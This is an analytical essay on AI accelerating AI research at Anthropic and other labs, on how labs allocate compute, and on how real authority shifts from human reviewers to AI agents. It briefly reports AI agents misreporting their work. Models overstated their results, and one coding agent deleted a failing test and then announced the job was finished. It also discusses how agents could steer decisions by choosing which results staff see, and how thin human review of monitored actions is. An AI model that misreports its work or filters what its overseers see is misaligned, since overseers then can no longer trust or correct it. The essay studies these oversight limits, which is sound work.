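*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the fullest account of the method. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 research and development tasks. It grouped these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation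 levels.

The 26% Campbell reported is for August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

These results have weaknesses. Claude judged how much Claude had done, and using a second copy as the rater doesn't remove errors that both copies share. Work that leaves little written record, such as a conversation about which idea to pursue, is probably under-represented. A share of tasks can also differ from a share of the important work, since one meeting about what to train next might determine the next three months of work.

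The rise from February is harder to dismiss, because a consistent bias would affect both dates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to automating it by the end of that year. This extends six months of growth a long way. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate on pacing.

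Anthropic also reportedly had about 30,000 agents active at once on one internal platform. This figure is less well documented than the 26% but plausible. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 in its work on overseeing agents. That is about 370 decisions a second, so 30,000 agents would each have made one about every 80 seconds.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

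METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up a leading developer. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a total effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free tokens.

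METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one measure of ability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models matter to this result because, as Mowshowitz points out, the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the rate.

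The estimate depends on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR thinks the rate of progress has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

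METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in research progress, not the share of research that AI performs. If progress has risen from one unit a year to two, AI accounts for 0.8 units of the increase, or 40% of all current progress. That 40% measures AI's effect on the result, which can be larger or smaller than its share of the labour.

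Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who saw everything might still not reach 80%.

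Anthropic's public and private statements differed, which is a reason to value METR's access. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

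A factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company meets it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

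### How much of the credit belongs to compute

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but objects to giving AI 80% of the credit. In the model described earlier, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has a reason to buy or reassign more chips for experiments. Tadepalli emphasises that METR ruled out training compute, but not research compute, as the cause of the acceleration.

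Suppose AI multiplies the productivity of researchers by K. If extra compute always costs the same and each unit of progress keeps the same value, the company does best to multiply its research compute by K as well. Progress then grows by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labour provides 55% of this growth and compute provides 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives:

- AI's direct effect on researchers: 0.55 × 80% = 44%
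- extra research compute: 0.45 × 80% = 36%
- causes that the calculation leaves unexplained: 20%

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, also highlights Tadepalli's evidence from METR's interviews. One researcher is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and another describes trying ten ideas at once to see which work.

The weakest assumption is that compute has a constant price. A company that wants more research chips has to outbid other buyers or divert chips from serving customers, and each additional batch is likely to cost more. Anthropic used expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that it was already paying extra for speed.

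The model can accommodate a rising price. If each doubling of research compute multiplies the cost of the next unit by 2^g, the best response to a K-fold rise in productivity is to multiply compute by K^s, where

s = 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + g)

AI's direct share of the growth is then 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45s).

| Price of the next unit after each doubling | Growth in research compute when AI doubles productivity | AI's direct share of labour and compute growth | The same, as a share of the whole acceleration |
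| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 2.0 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 1.2 times | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli's claim that AI deserves less than half the credit is therefore fragile in this version of the model, because it fails once the price rises by more than about 15% with each doubling. METR's 80% figure holds only if the price rises much more steeply, by about 2.5 times per doubling, and extra research compute explains all of the other 20%. AI's true share of the credit could easily be between the two estimates.

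Two further arguments support Tadepalli's view. First, if ideas and experiments are hard to substitute for each other, as the interviews suggest, more of the progress is attributed to compute. Barlark reports that AI's share then stays below 75% even if the price quadruples with each doubling. Second, Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below one half, and AI's direct share at a constant price would fall below 40%. Companies in a race may not divide their budgets in that proportion, though.

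Anthropic's accounts show that spending on everything other than serving customers rose about fivefold in a year, which fits the premise that research compute grew quickly. But the argument depends on how much of that growth would have happened without AI agents, and the accounts don't show this.

METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by "credit". If Anthropic bought more chips because its agents had made researchers more productive, AI caused both the direct gain and the purchase, and the 80% figure could be right. Tadepalli's split is more useful for estimating what would happen if Anthropic had the same agents but no extra research chips.

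How much faster researchers must be working also depends on the outcome of this dispute. Cotra starts from a doubling of overall progress and infers that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, and compute grows only at its old rate, researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. If research compute grew in step with productivity, as in Tadepalli's constant-price case, researchers would need to be only two to three times as productive before that adjustment.

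Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold. Staff surveys are poor evidence for such a number. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found problems with the sample size, framing and answer options. It also cited its own research on how poorly calibrated people's answers to such questions are. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the company's survey has no clear link to any particular notion of uplift.

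### Limits on what AI researchers can do

AI agents are much better at carrying out research than at devising it. Anthropic describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. But in that test, someone else has already chosen the question and found the answer.

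Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that models can invent one.

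In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Together, the two studies cover only two questions and one training method, and the models they tested now have stronger successors. Still, in both studies the agents could run experiments but couldn't turn them into a good new result.

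METR's findings inside Anthropic are consistent with this. According to Globaia's summary, the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI can't yet make a major advance on its own in the stages of training that matter most, although staff describe "signs of life". Research can speed up a lot even if people still supply the ideas.

A shortage of compute could limit progress even if agents became excellent researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that a runaway acceleration requires labour to substitute easily for research compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case where it doesn't. With labour and compute measured relative to today's levels and given equal weight, the formula is

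progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is −0.2 and compute stays fixed, the second term approaches zero as labour grows, and progress levels off at 2^5 = 32 times today's pace, which Forethought rounds to 30. This ceiling is too high to matter yet. Ten times the labour would make progress 2.8 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times in a model with equal exponents and no ceiling. In both models, more agents make extra research chips more valuable, which gives a company a reason to raise its internal share.

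### Whether any company passes the system or labour test

No published evidence shows that any company passes either test.

A company passes the system test only if its agents use or direct more than half of its compute. At five agents per H100e, Anthropic's reported 30,000 agents need about 6,000 H100e, or 0.5% of its estimated fleet at the end of 2025. Under the least favourable assumptions above, they need about 100,000 H100e, or 8%. Agents on other platforms would add to this, but Anthropic could pass only if its agents also directed a very large volume of experiments and training. If 73% of its compute was internal in the first half of 2026, agents would have had to use or direct more than two thirds of that internal compute. Anthropic hasn't published what its agents launch, so this is possible but unproven.

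Other companies seem further from the point where internal AI outweighs the rest of their computing. OpenAI's internal share was about half in 2025, so its agents would have had to use or direct practically every internal chip to reach that point. Google as a whole falls short of it if its agents' compute is all internal, because its internal share is below one half.

The labour test is closer. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development and collaborates on at least another 64%. Suppose all tasks are equally large, and Claude does 90% of the work on those it leads and none on those where it neither leads nor collaborates. It would then need to do at least 42% of the work on the collaborative tasks to do more than half of the total. The index doesn't measure that percentage, and it doesn't cover sales, legal work or the rest of the company.

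Another measure is the share of research output that would disappear without AI. That share is more than half if AI has more than doubled what researchers produce, and Kwa's and Cotra's estimates both imply that it has for Anthropic's research staff. Those estimates depend on models of how research works, and METR's lower plausible figure of 1.3 times the old rate of progress would be consistent with a much smaller gain. People also still choose most of the research that AI speeds up.

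## Who decides where the compute goes

People still choose most of the research at AI companies and decide how many chips it gets. Compute allocation, the division of a company's compute among uses and teams, works much like a budget. Teams ask for more than the company has, and a few executives decide which teams get less than they requested.

### OpenAI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on Matthew Berman's podcast in October 2025 that the company allocated compute at three levels. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who then ran the applications business, set the split between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research divided the research portion among projects. A small operations team reassigned chips as projects started and finished. The internal share depended mainly on Altman and Simo's decision, because moving chips between research projects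 leaves it unchanged.

Earlier that year, OpenAI had taken chips away from research to serve an image generator, which launched in March 2025 and became so popular that the company ran short of chips. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, Brockman called the transfer painful and described it as "sacrificing the future for the present". He didn't say how large the transfer was, so its effect on the internal share is unknown.

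In 2026 OpenAI cancelled Sora, its video generator. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman explained that the company was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to concentrate on areas that support one another. In an interview that Versolexis transcribed, he named a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems as the top two priorities, and still expected to have too little compute for those two alone. Cancelling a product raises the internal share of compute only if the freed chips go to research rather than to another product.

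Brockman's power over these decisions has grown. Fortune (2025) described him as the leader of OpenAI's data centre expansion. At that stage, Simo oversaw more than half the workforce and nearly all of the business, while Altman handled research and compute (Hinchliffe, 2026). Simo went on medical leave in spring 2026 and gave up the job in July. Brockman took permanent control of product strategy and continued to manage infrastructure, according to The Key Executives. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that several more senior people left in August, including the heads of safety and ethics. Parekh's *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (2026) cites an account in The Verge that by then Brockman ran the company from day to day, though Altman was still chief executive.

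One person therefore oversees both the chip supply and the products that compete with research for chips. It isn't clear from these reports whether Altman still makes the final decision on how to divide chips between research and products.

### Google

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, helps allocate compute himself. In April 2026 he told the technology podcast Cheeky Pint that he sets aside an hour a week for it, with figures on how much compute each project and team uses. Even Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, needs some of the same chips. Pichai looks forward to getting AI advice on these decisions. He thinks the models are already capable of giving it and that the remaining obstacle is connecting the company's data.

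According to Alphabet's chief financial officer, when Search, Cloud or Waymo requests compute, finance staff ask what return to expect. Some returns are near-term and fairly certain, while others are long-term bets. Gemini and the other frontier models are harder to judge this way because every part of the company relies on them.

On an earnings call in July 2026, Pichai said Google's first priority was keeping enough chips to compete in developing artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's frontier research gets compute first and that Google plans for its other businesses afterwards. Pichai was more open about the cost in October, when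 he described this as "forgoing short-term revenues". Google Cloud's revenue had grown 82% in a year, to $24.8 billion in the second quarter, so the lost sales could be substantial, but Pichai didn't estimate them.

In the April interview, however, Pichai called commitments to cloud customers "sacrosanct". Research and signed contracts can't both come first when chips run short. The two statements are compatible if research gets priority when Google draws up its plans, and contracts bind the company once it has signed them. Google plans two to three years ahead, and Pichai said in the October interview that the current supply reflects decisions from 2024. Google therefore makes much of the choice between research and customers years before anyone uses the chips.

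If a company protects the compute allocated to research and contracted customers, any shortage falls on its other uses. Suppose it plans for 100 units of compute, with 30 for research, 40 for contracted customers and 30 for its own consumer products and new customers. If only 80 units arrive, research and contracted customers keep their full allocations, and the other uses drop from 30 units to 10. Research's share of the total rises from 30% to 37.5%, although it gains no compute.

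The internal share of compute for Google as a whole is below one half, even though research gets priority. Haranas reports that Google increasingly puts its TPUs in customers' buildings or in other companies' data centres, which lets it serve some customers without using space in its own. If those chips no longer count as Google's, its internal share will rise without any change in its research.

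Google DeepMind kept its priority through a reorganisation that reduced its independence. On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis moved from head of the lab to chair, with fewer management duties, and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over. The next day, staff learned that some teams would move from the lab into Google itself. *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, links the changes to Google's effort to catch up with its rivals. The report, based on interviews with seven people who know about Gemini's development, also describes the changes as a further step in the lab's loss of autonomy since Google bought it in 2014.

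### Customers now or better models later

A chip that serves a customer earns money today, while the same chip used for research might lead to a model that earns much more later, or to nothing. Altman described the cost of research in August 2025: "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company" (Willison, 2025). But such a company probably wouldn't stay profitable for long, because its customers could leave for a rival with a better model.

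OpenAI has adopted a measure that puts both uses on one scale. In a memo to staff on 3 December 2026, Brockman named "time-discounted revenue" as the company's main metric, in place of the number of users, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*, reports. The usual formula is:

**value today = future revenue ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years**

Suppose OpenAI discounts future revenue by 30% a year, and a customer pays $10 now for an hour of a chip's time. To be worth as much, an hour spent on research would have to earn $16.90 if it pays off in two years, or $11.40 if it pays off in six months. Brockman also told staff that two years is an extremely long time in AI and that most projects should aim for a shorter horizon, such as six months, according to *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Exploratory research does worst under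 a rule like this, because its payoff is late and hard to predict.

The pressure comes from OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public in 2027. Its revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about 20% below its target for the quarter. Yildirim (2026) notes in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* that Altman had earlier attributed the delay in the share sale to the need to make decisions that weren't obviously good for shareholders. A strict revenue target would make such decisions harder. But research won't necessarily lose chips. 凤凰网 reports that Brockman expects frontier reasoning models to remain OpenAI's steadiest investment, as the main source of its revenue over the next two years.

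In the same memo, Brockman argued that greater efficiency would free compute for earning revenue, but it could equally free compute for research. Suppose a company uses 50 units for research and 50 for customers, then finds a way to serve the same customers with 25. The internal share rises from 50% to 75% if research gets the freed units, and stays at 50% if the company uses them to serve more customers. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 look more like the first outcome, since most of the increase in compute spending went on things other than serving customers.

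Customers can also pay for research. At Anthropic's 85% margin, each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in about $6.67. If Anthropic moved one chip from research to serving customers, and could use the revenue to rent more research chips at the same price, research would lose one chip and gain 6.67, so the internal share of compute would rise. This assumes that new customers are as profitable as existing ones and that compute is the only cost of serving them, but research would still gain at a much lower margin.

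When a company can't buy more chips quickly, serving customers leaves fewer chips for research, as happened at OpenAI in March 2025. The conflict is weaker over several years, because revenue from customers pays for new data centres. Companies can also pay more to get compute sooner. Anthropic bought expensive short-term compute in 2026, and Google leased some to help its customers.

Competition can push the internal share in either direction. A company that falls behind has a reason to put more into research, as Google did. But if the leading models improve at about the same rate, customers have less reason to prefer one, and the company with the most chips to run its model has an advantage. Brockman suggested in June 2026 that the lab with the most compute would then win, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. More productive researchers push the share up,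 long contracts with customers hold it down, and a product that suddenly becomes popular can lower it within days.

### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

The best-documented dispute over compute allocation took place entirely on the research side. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior researcher, led it. OpenAI publicly promised the work 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date", over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, a few days after Sutskever and Leike left.

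Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said the team never received close to the promised amount. OpenAI set aside no separate compute for the team, which got a much smaller allocation from the company's ordinary compute budget. OpenAI reassessed that budget every quarter, so the team had to compete with other teams for compute each time, even though the commitment was for four years.

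Between these reviews, researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute. The sources told Kahn that senior staff routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Vice president of research Bob McGrew told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

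The promise was ambiguous from the start. "Secured to date" tied the amount to the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so as the company grew, it could keep the promise with a smaller share of its chips. "Secured" could also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year.

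These readings differ greatly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and tripled that every year, reaching 2,700 units in the fourth. Over the four years it would have 4,000 unit-years, where a unit-year is one unit running for a year.

| Reading of the promise | Units in each of the four years | Total unit-years | Portion of all OpenAI's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 2% |
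| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Most of it in the fourth year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 20 | 0.5% |

Someone who took the promise to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing would have expected 800 unit-years, ten times the amount under the most generous reading.

The ambiguity also makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke its word. The sources' account rules out the team receiving 20% of the 2023 amount in the first year, but it doesn't rule out 5%, because Kahn gives no figure for what the team received. But OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so the team could not use any chips promised for later years.

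OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike, who had written after resigning that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. The passages Kahn quotes from their reply don't mention the 20%.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been unhappy with the company. They agreed on the main point, part of which Leike supported under his own name, but disagreed about the cause. Five of them said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning.

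The internal share would not have revealed any of this, because it counts safety research and capabilities research together.

### Two theories of power inside organisations

Researchers studied why some departments get their way long before anyone rationed AI chips. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) explained a department's power by the division of labour rather than the personalities of managers. They argued that a unit becomes powerful when other units depend on it more than it depends on them.

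According to Hickson and colleagues, three conditions produce this dependence. The unit copes with uncertainty that would otherwise disrupt other units. Its work is central, meaning that it connects to many other units and that the organisation would soon suffer if it stopped. And nobody else can easily do the same work. The first condition requires coping with uncertainty, not just facing it, so a sales department gains power by keeping orders steady in an unpredictable market.

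The evidence for the theory is mixed. Saunders (1990) tested a modified version in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, using questionnaires and interviews of 54 administrators at five universities, and found partial support. Clegg argued in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that the theory remained open to an older objection to such models, that they neglect how people in organisations actually use power.

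Salancik and Pfeffer (1974), in *The bases and use of power in organizational decision making*, studied how departments at a large American university gained and used power. They asked department heads to rate one another's departments, and compared the ratings with each department's characteristics and the resources it received. Power was most closely related to a department's success in winning outside grants and contracts, which the whole university valued, followed closely by national prestige and the size of the graduate programme. Powerful departments did best in the competition for graduate fellowships, the scarcest and most important resource in the study. Power made no difference to summer fellowships for staff, the least scarce and least important.

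In a companion paper, Pfeffer and Salancik found that powerful departments received a larger share of the university's budget, even after allowing for workload, national rank and the number of staff. Together the papers describe a loop in which a department gains power by bringing in something the organisation needs, then uses that power to get a larger share of scarce resources.

Compute is scarce and important enough at an AI company for people to fight over it, but neither theory implies that a unit has power merely because it uses most of it. A research group that needs 60% of the chips depends heavily on whoever hands them out. Its power comes from supplying the models that every product runs on. By the criteria of Hickson and colleagues, the group copes well with uncertainty and is hard to replace, but the company wouldn't suffer immediately if its work stopped. Customers would notice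 a ChatGPT outage within minutes but might not notice a halt in research for months. That helps explain why research gave up chips in March 2025.

Superalignment was in an even weaker position, because no product depended on its results. The source who said that the shortages began before Sutskever fell out with Altman supports this explanation. The five who saw the shortages get worse afterwards support a more personal one, and both could be true. Brockman's rise also fits the theory, since every part of OpenAI lacked chips and he led the effort to get more. Simo's illness and the departures of other executives helped him too.

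Salancik and Pfeffer's loop can favour either research or products, depending on what the company most needs from outside. Researchers are like the departments that win grants while investors are paying for the prospect of better models, but product teams take on that role when the company is about to sell shares and has missed its revenue target. Salancik and Pfeffer argue in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It* that power helps an organisation face reality while it shifts with current needs, but shields the organisation from reality once it is fixed in formal authority and rules. Giving research a permanent first call on compute could shield a company in this way if its needs changed.

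The comparison with universities fails in several ways. Professors share decisions through committees and often control the grants they win, whereas executives at an AI company can take chips from a research group whenever they choose. Priority for compute didn't protect Google DeepMind's independence. It had that priority both before and after Google replaced the lab's head and moved some of its teams elsewhere.

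Unlike a department, internal AI has no seat on a committee and no budget to defend. The executives who approve a training run keep the formal authority to stop it, even if it occupies 50,000 chips. AI agents can influence the next allocation only through the people who make it, for example by choosing which results those people see or by giving the kind of advice that Pichai hopes to get.

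## How decisions pass from staff to AI systems

When a manager approves a plan without time to examine it, whoever wrote the plan has in effect made the decision, even though the manager had the right to refuse. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this situation that distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome. In the model, real authority depends on who has the information. The paper's examples involve people, such as boards and managers, but the same reasoning applies when an AI agent proposes an experiment and a researcher approves it.

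### Aghion and Tirole's model

The model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who works for the principal. "Subordinate" is clearer than "agent" here, because this party need not be an AI agent. The two have to pick one project from several or do nothing. At first they can't tell the projects apart, and some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing.

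Both then investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. More effort raises either probability, at an increasing cost. This can end in three ways:

- With probability E, the principal knows the projects' worth and picks the best one for the principal, whatever the subordinate proposes.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the subordinate knows. The principal approves the subordinate's proposal because it is better than doing nothing.
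- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither knows and no project goes ahead.

The subordinate's proposal therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e. In that case the principal could refuse the proposal but has no information to justify doing so, so the approval is a formality.

How much this costs the principal depends on congruence, the degree to which the two parties want the same thing. If the principal's favourite project is worth B to the principal, the subordinate's favourite is worth αB on average, where the congruence α is more than 0 and at most 1. In the simplest version, α is the probability that both have the same favourite. The principal's expected gain is:

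**E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − cost of investigating**

A human subordinate might favour a project because it helps their career. An AI agent's training may have rewarded something other than what the company wants, such as passing automatic tests instead of fixing the underlying fault. For such an agent, α measures how often the rewarded aim and the company's aim lead to the same proposal.

The principal also investigates less when congruence is higher, because the marginal value of E to the principal is (1 − αe)B. With e at 0.9, that value is 0.55B when α is 0.5, but only 0.11B, about a fifth as much, when α is 0.99. Making AI agents share the company's aims more closely can therefore give them more real authority.

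The model's account of effort applies poorly to AI. Human subordinates put in less effort when they expect their boss to overrule them, so the boss can sometimes gain by checking less. An AI agent's effort depends on its training and the compute it gets, so a company has little reason to fear that checking will reduce it.

### A hundred times as many proposals

A hypothetical research group makes 100 decisions a week about experiments. Its AI agents can work out the best option in 90% of cases, so e is 0.9. The staff have time to investigate 80 decisions properly, so E is 0.8. The group then gets enough chips to run many more agents, and the number of decisions and proposals grows a hundredfold, but the staff can still investigate only 80 decisions a week.

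| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions a week | 100 | 10,000 |
| Agents' proposals | 90 | 9,000 |
| Decisions that staff investigate | 80 | 80 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Probability that the agents' proposal prevails | 18% | 89% |
| Decisions in which it prevails | 18 | 8,928 |

The agents now determine almost all the outcomes, even though the staff have kept all their rights, do as much checking as before and can still veto any proposal.

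Better alignment reduces the harm from this shift in authority but not the shift itself. With capacity fixed at 80 investigations, the agents' proposals prevail in 8,928 decisions a week at any value of α, because α does not appear in (1 − E)e. If α is 0.5, the agents choose something other than the staff's favourite in 4,464 of these decisions. If α is 0.99, they do so in 89.

The company may welcome the shift. If a decision is worth 1 when it matches the staff's favourite and 0 when it doesn't, the group's output still rises from 89 to 4,544 a week with α at 0.5. This calculation favours the agents because it assumes that a mismatched decision wastes an opportunity but does no damage. With α at 0.99, if one in a hundred mismatches caused a serious accident, the company would have about one a week.

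The staff could also choose to investigate the 80 most valuable decisions. If those carried half of the total value, the staff would keep control over that half. But someone would have to find those 80 among the 10,000, and if agents did the sorting, the agents would control what the staff saw.

Internal compute affects E mainly by increasing the number of proposals, so a company that uses its chips for one long training run barely changes E.

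### Why reviewers may fall further behind

The staff's capacity to review may shrink. Researchers learn about an experiment by running it themselves, but when they supervise agents they have to make a separate effort to understand what the agents did.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes human code review as a new bottleneck and reports that staff have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. It also reports that staff correct Claude, or take over from it, less often than they did a year earlier. Anthropic treats this as a sign that Claude's code has improved, and it has other evidence of improvement, but corrections would also fall if people checked less. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Although this is only one person's remark, it fairly describes a low E.

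Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer present doesn't make oversight reliable, and that long use of AI weakens the skills an overseer needs. Their position paper draws on earlier research about automation. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, links the paper to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the better the automation, the less practice its operators get for when they have to step in.

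*Approval is not oversight* (Unless, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. In a trial of the agent with 1,053 paid testers, human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. This low catch rate suggests that people were approving commands they hadn't properly examined. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, since most requests may have deserved approval.

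This kind of fatigue matters most while people still make most decisions. In the original research group, halving E from 0.8 to 0.4 would raise the probability that the agents' proposals prevail from 18% to 54%. After the hundredfold increase, halving E would barely change the result, because the staff were already investigating less than 1% of decisions.

Reviewers also rely on what agents report about their own work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to examine 8,600 coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from the research organisation Transluce. The study found that agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of the Transluce sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had finished converting the whole set. A reviewer who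 read only the announcement would not have known that the test was missing.

Human subordinates may also withhold information. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains from helping the principal investigate only if β is greater than e, where β is the fraction of the subordinate's own benefit that remains when the principal's preferred project goes ahead, and e is how well informed the subordinate is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A very well-informed subordinate would therefore gain only if their interests matched the principal's almost perfectly. A company can avoid this problem with AI agents by logging everything they do, though someone still has to read the logs.

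### Anthropic's oversight figures

PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's September measurements, reports that in August monitoring covered 100% of the agents' actions and blocked 0.002%, and that people reviewed about 50 cases a week. 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* gives the blocked share as about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

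A billion decisions in August is about 226 million a week, of which the monitor would have blocked about 4,800. People reviewed one case for every 4.5 million decisions, so even if every review concerned a blocked action, they looked at only about 1% of the blocked actions.

Human review is tiny compared with the volume of AI activity, as in the invented example. But one in 4.5 million is not an estimate of E, because many of these decisions are presumably as small as opening a file, and a researcher who reads the final result of an experiment may be judging thousands of them at once. The 50 reviews also leave out the ordinary checking that staff do as they work.

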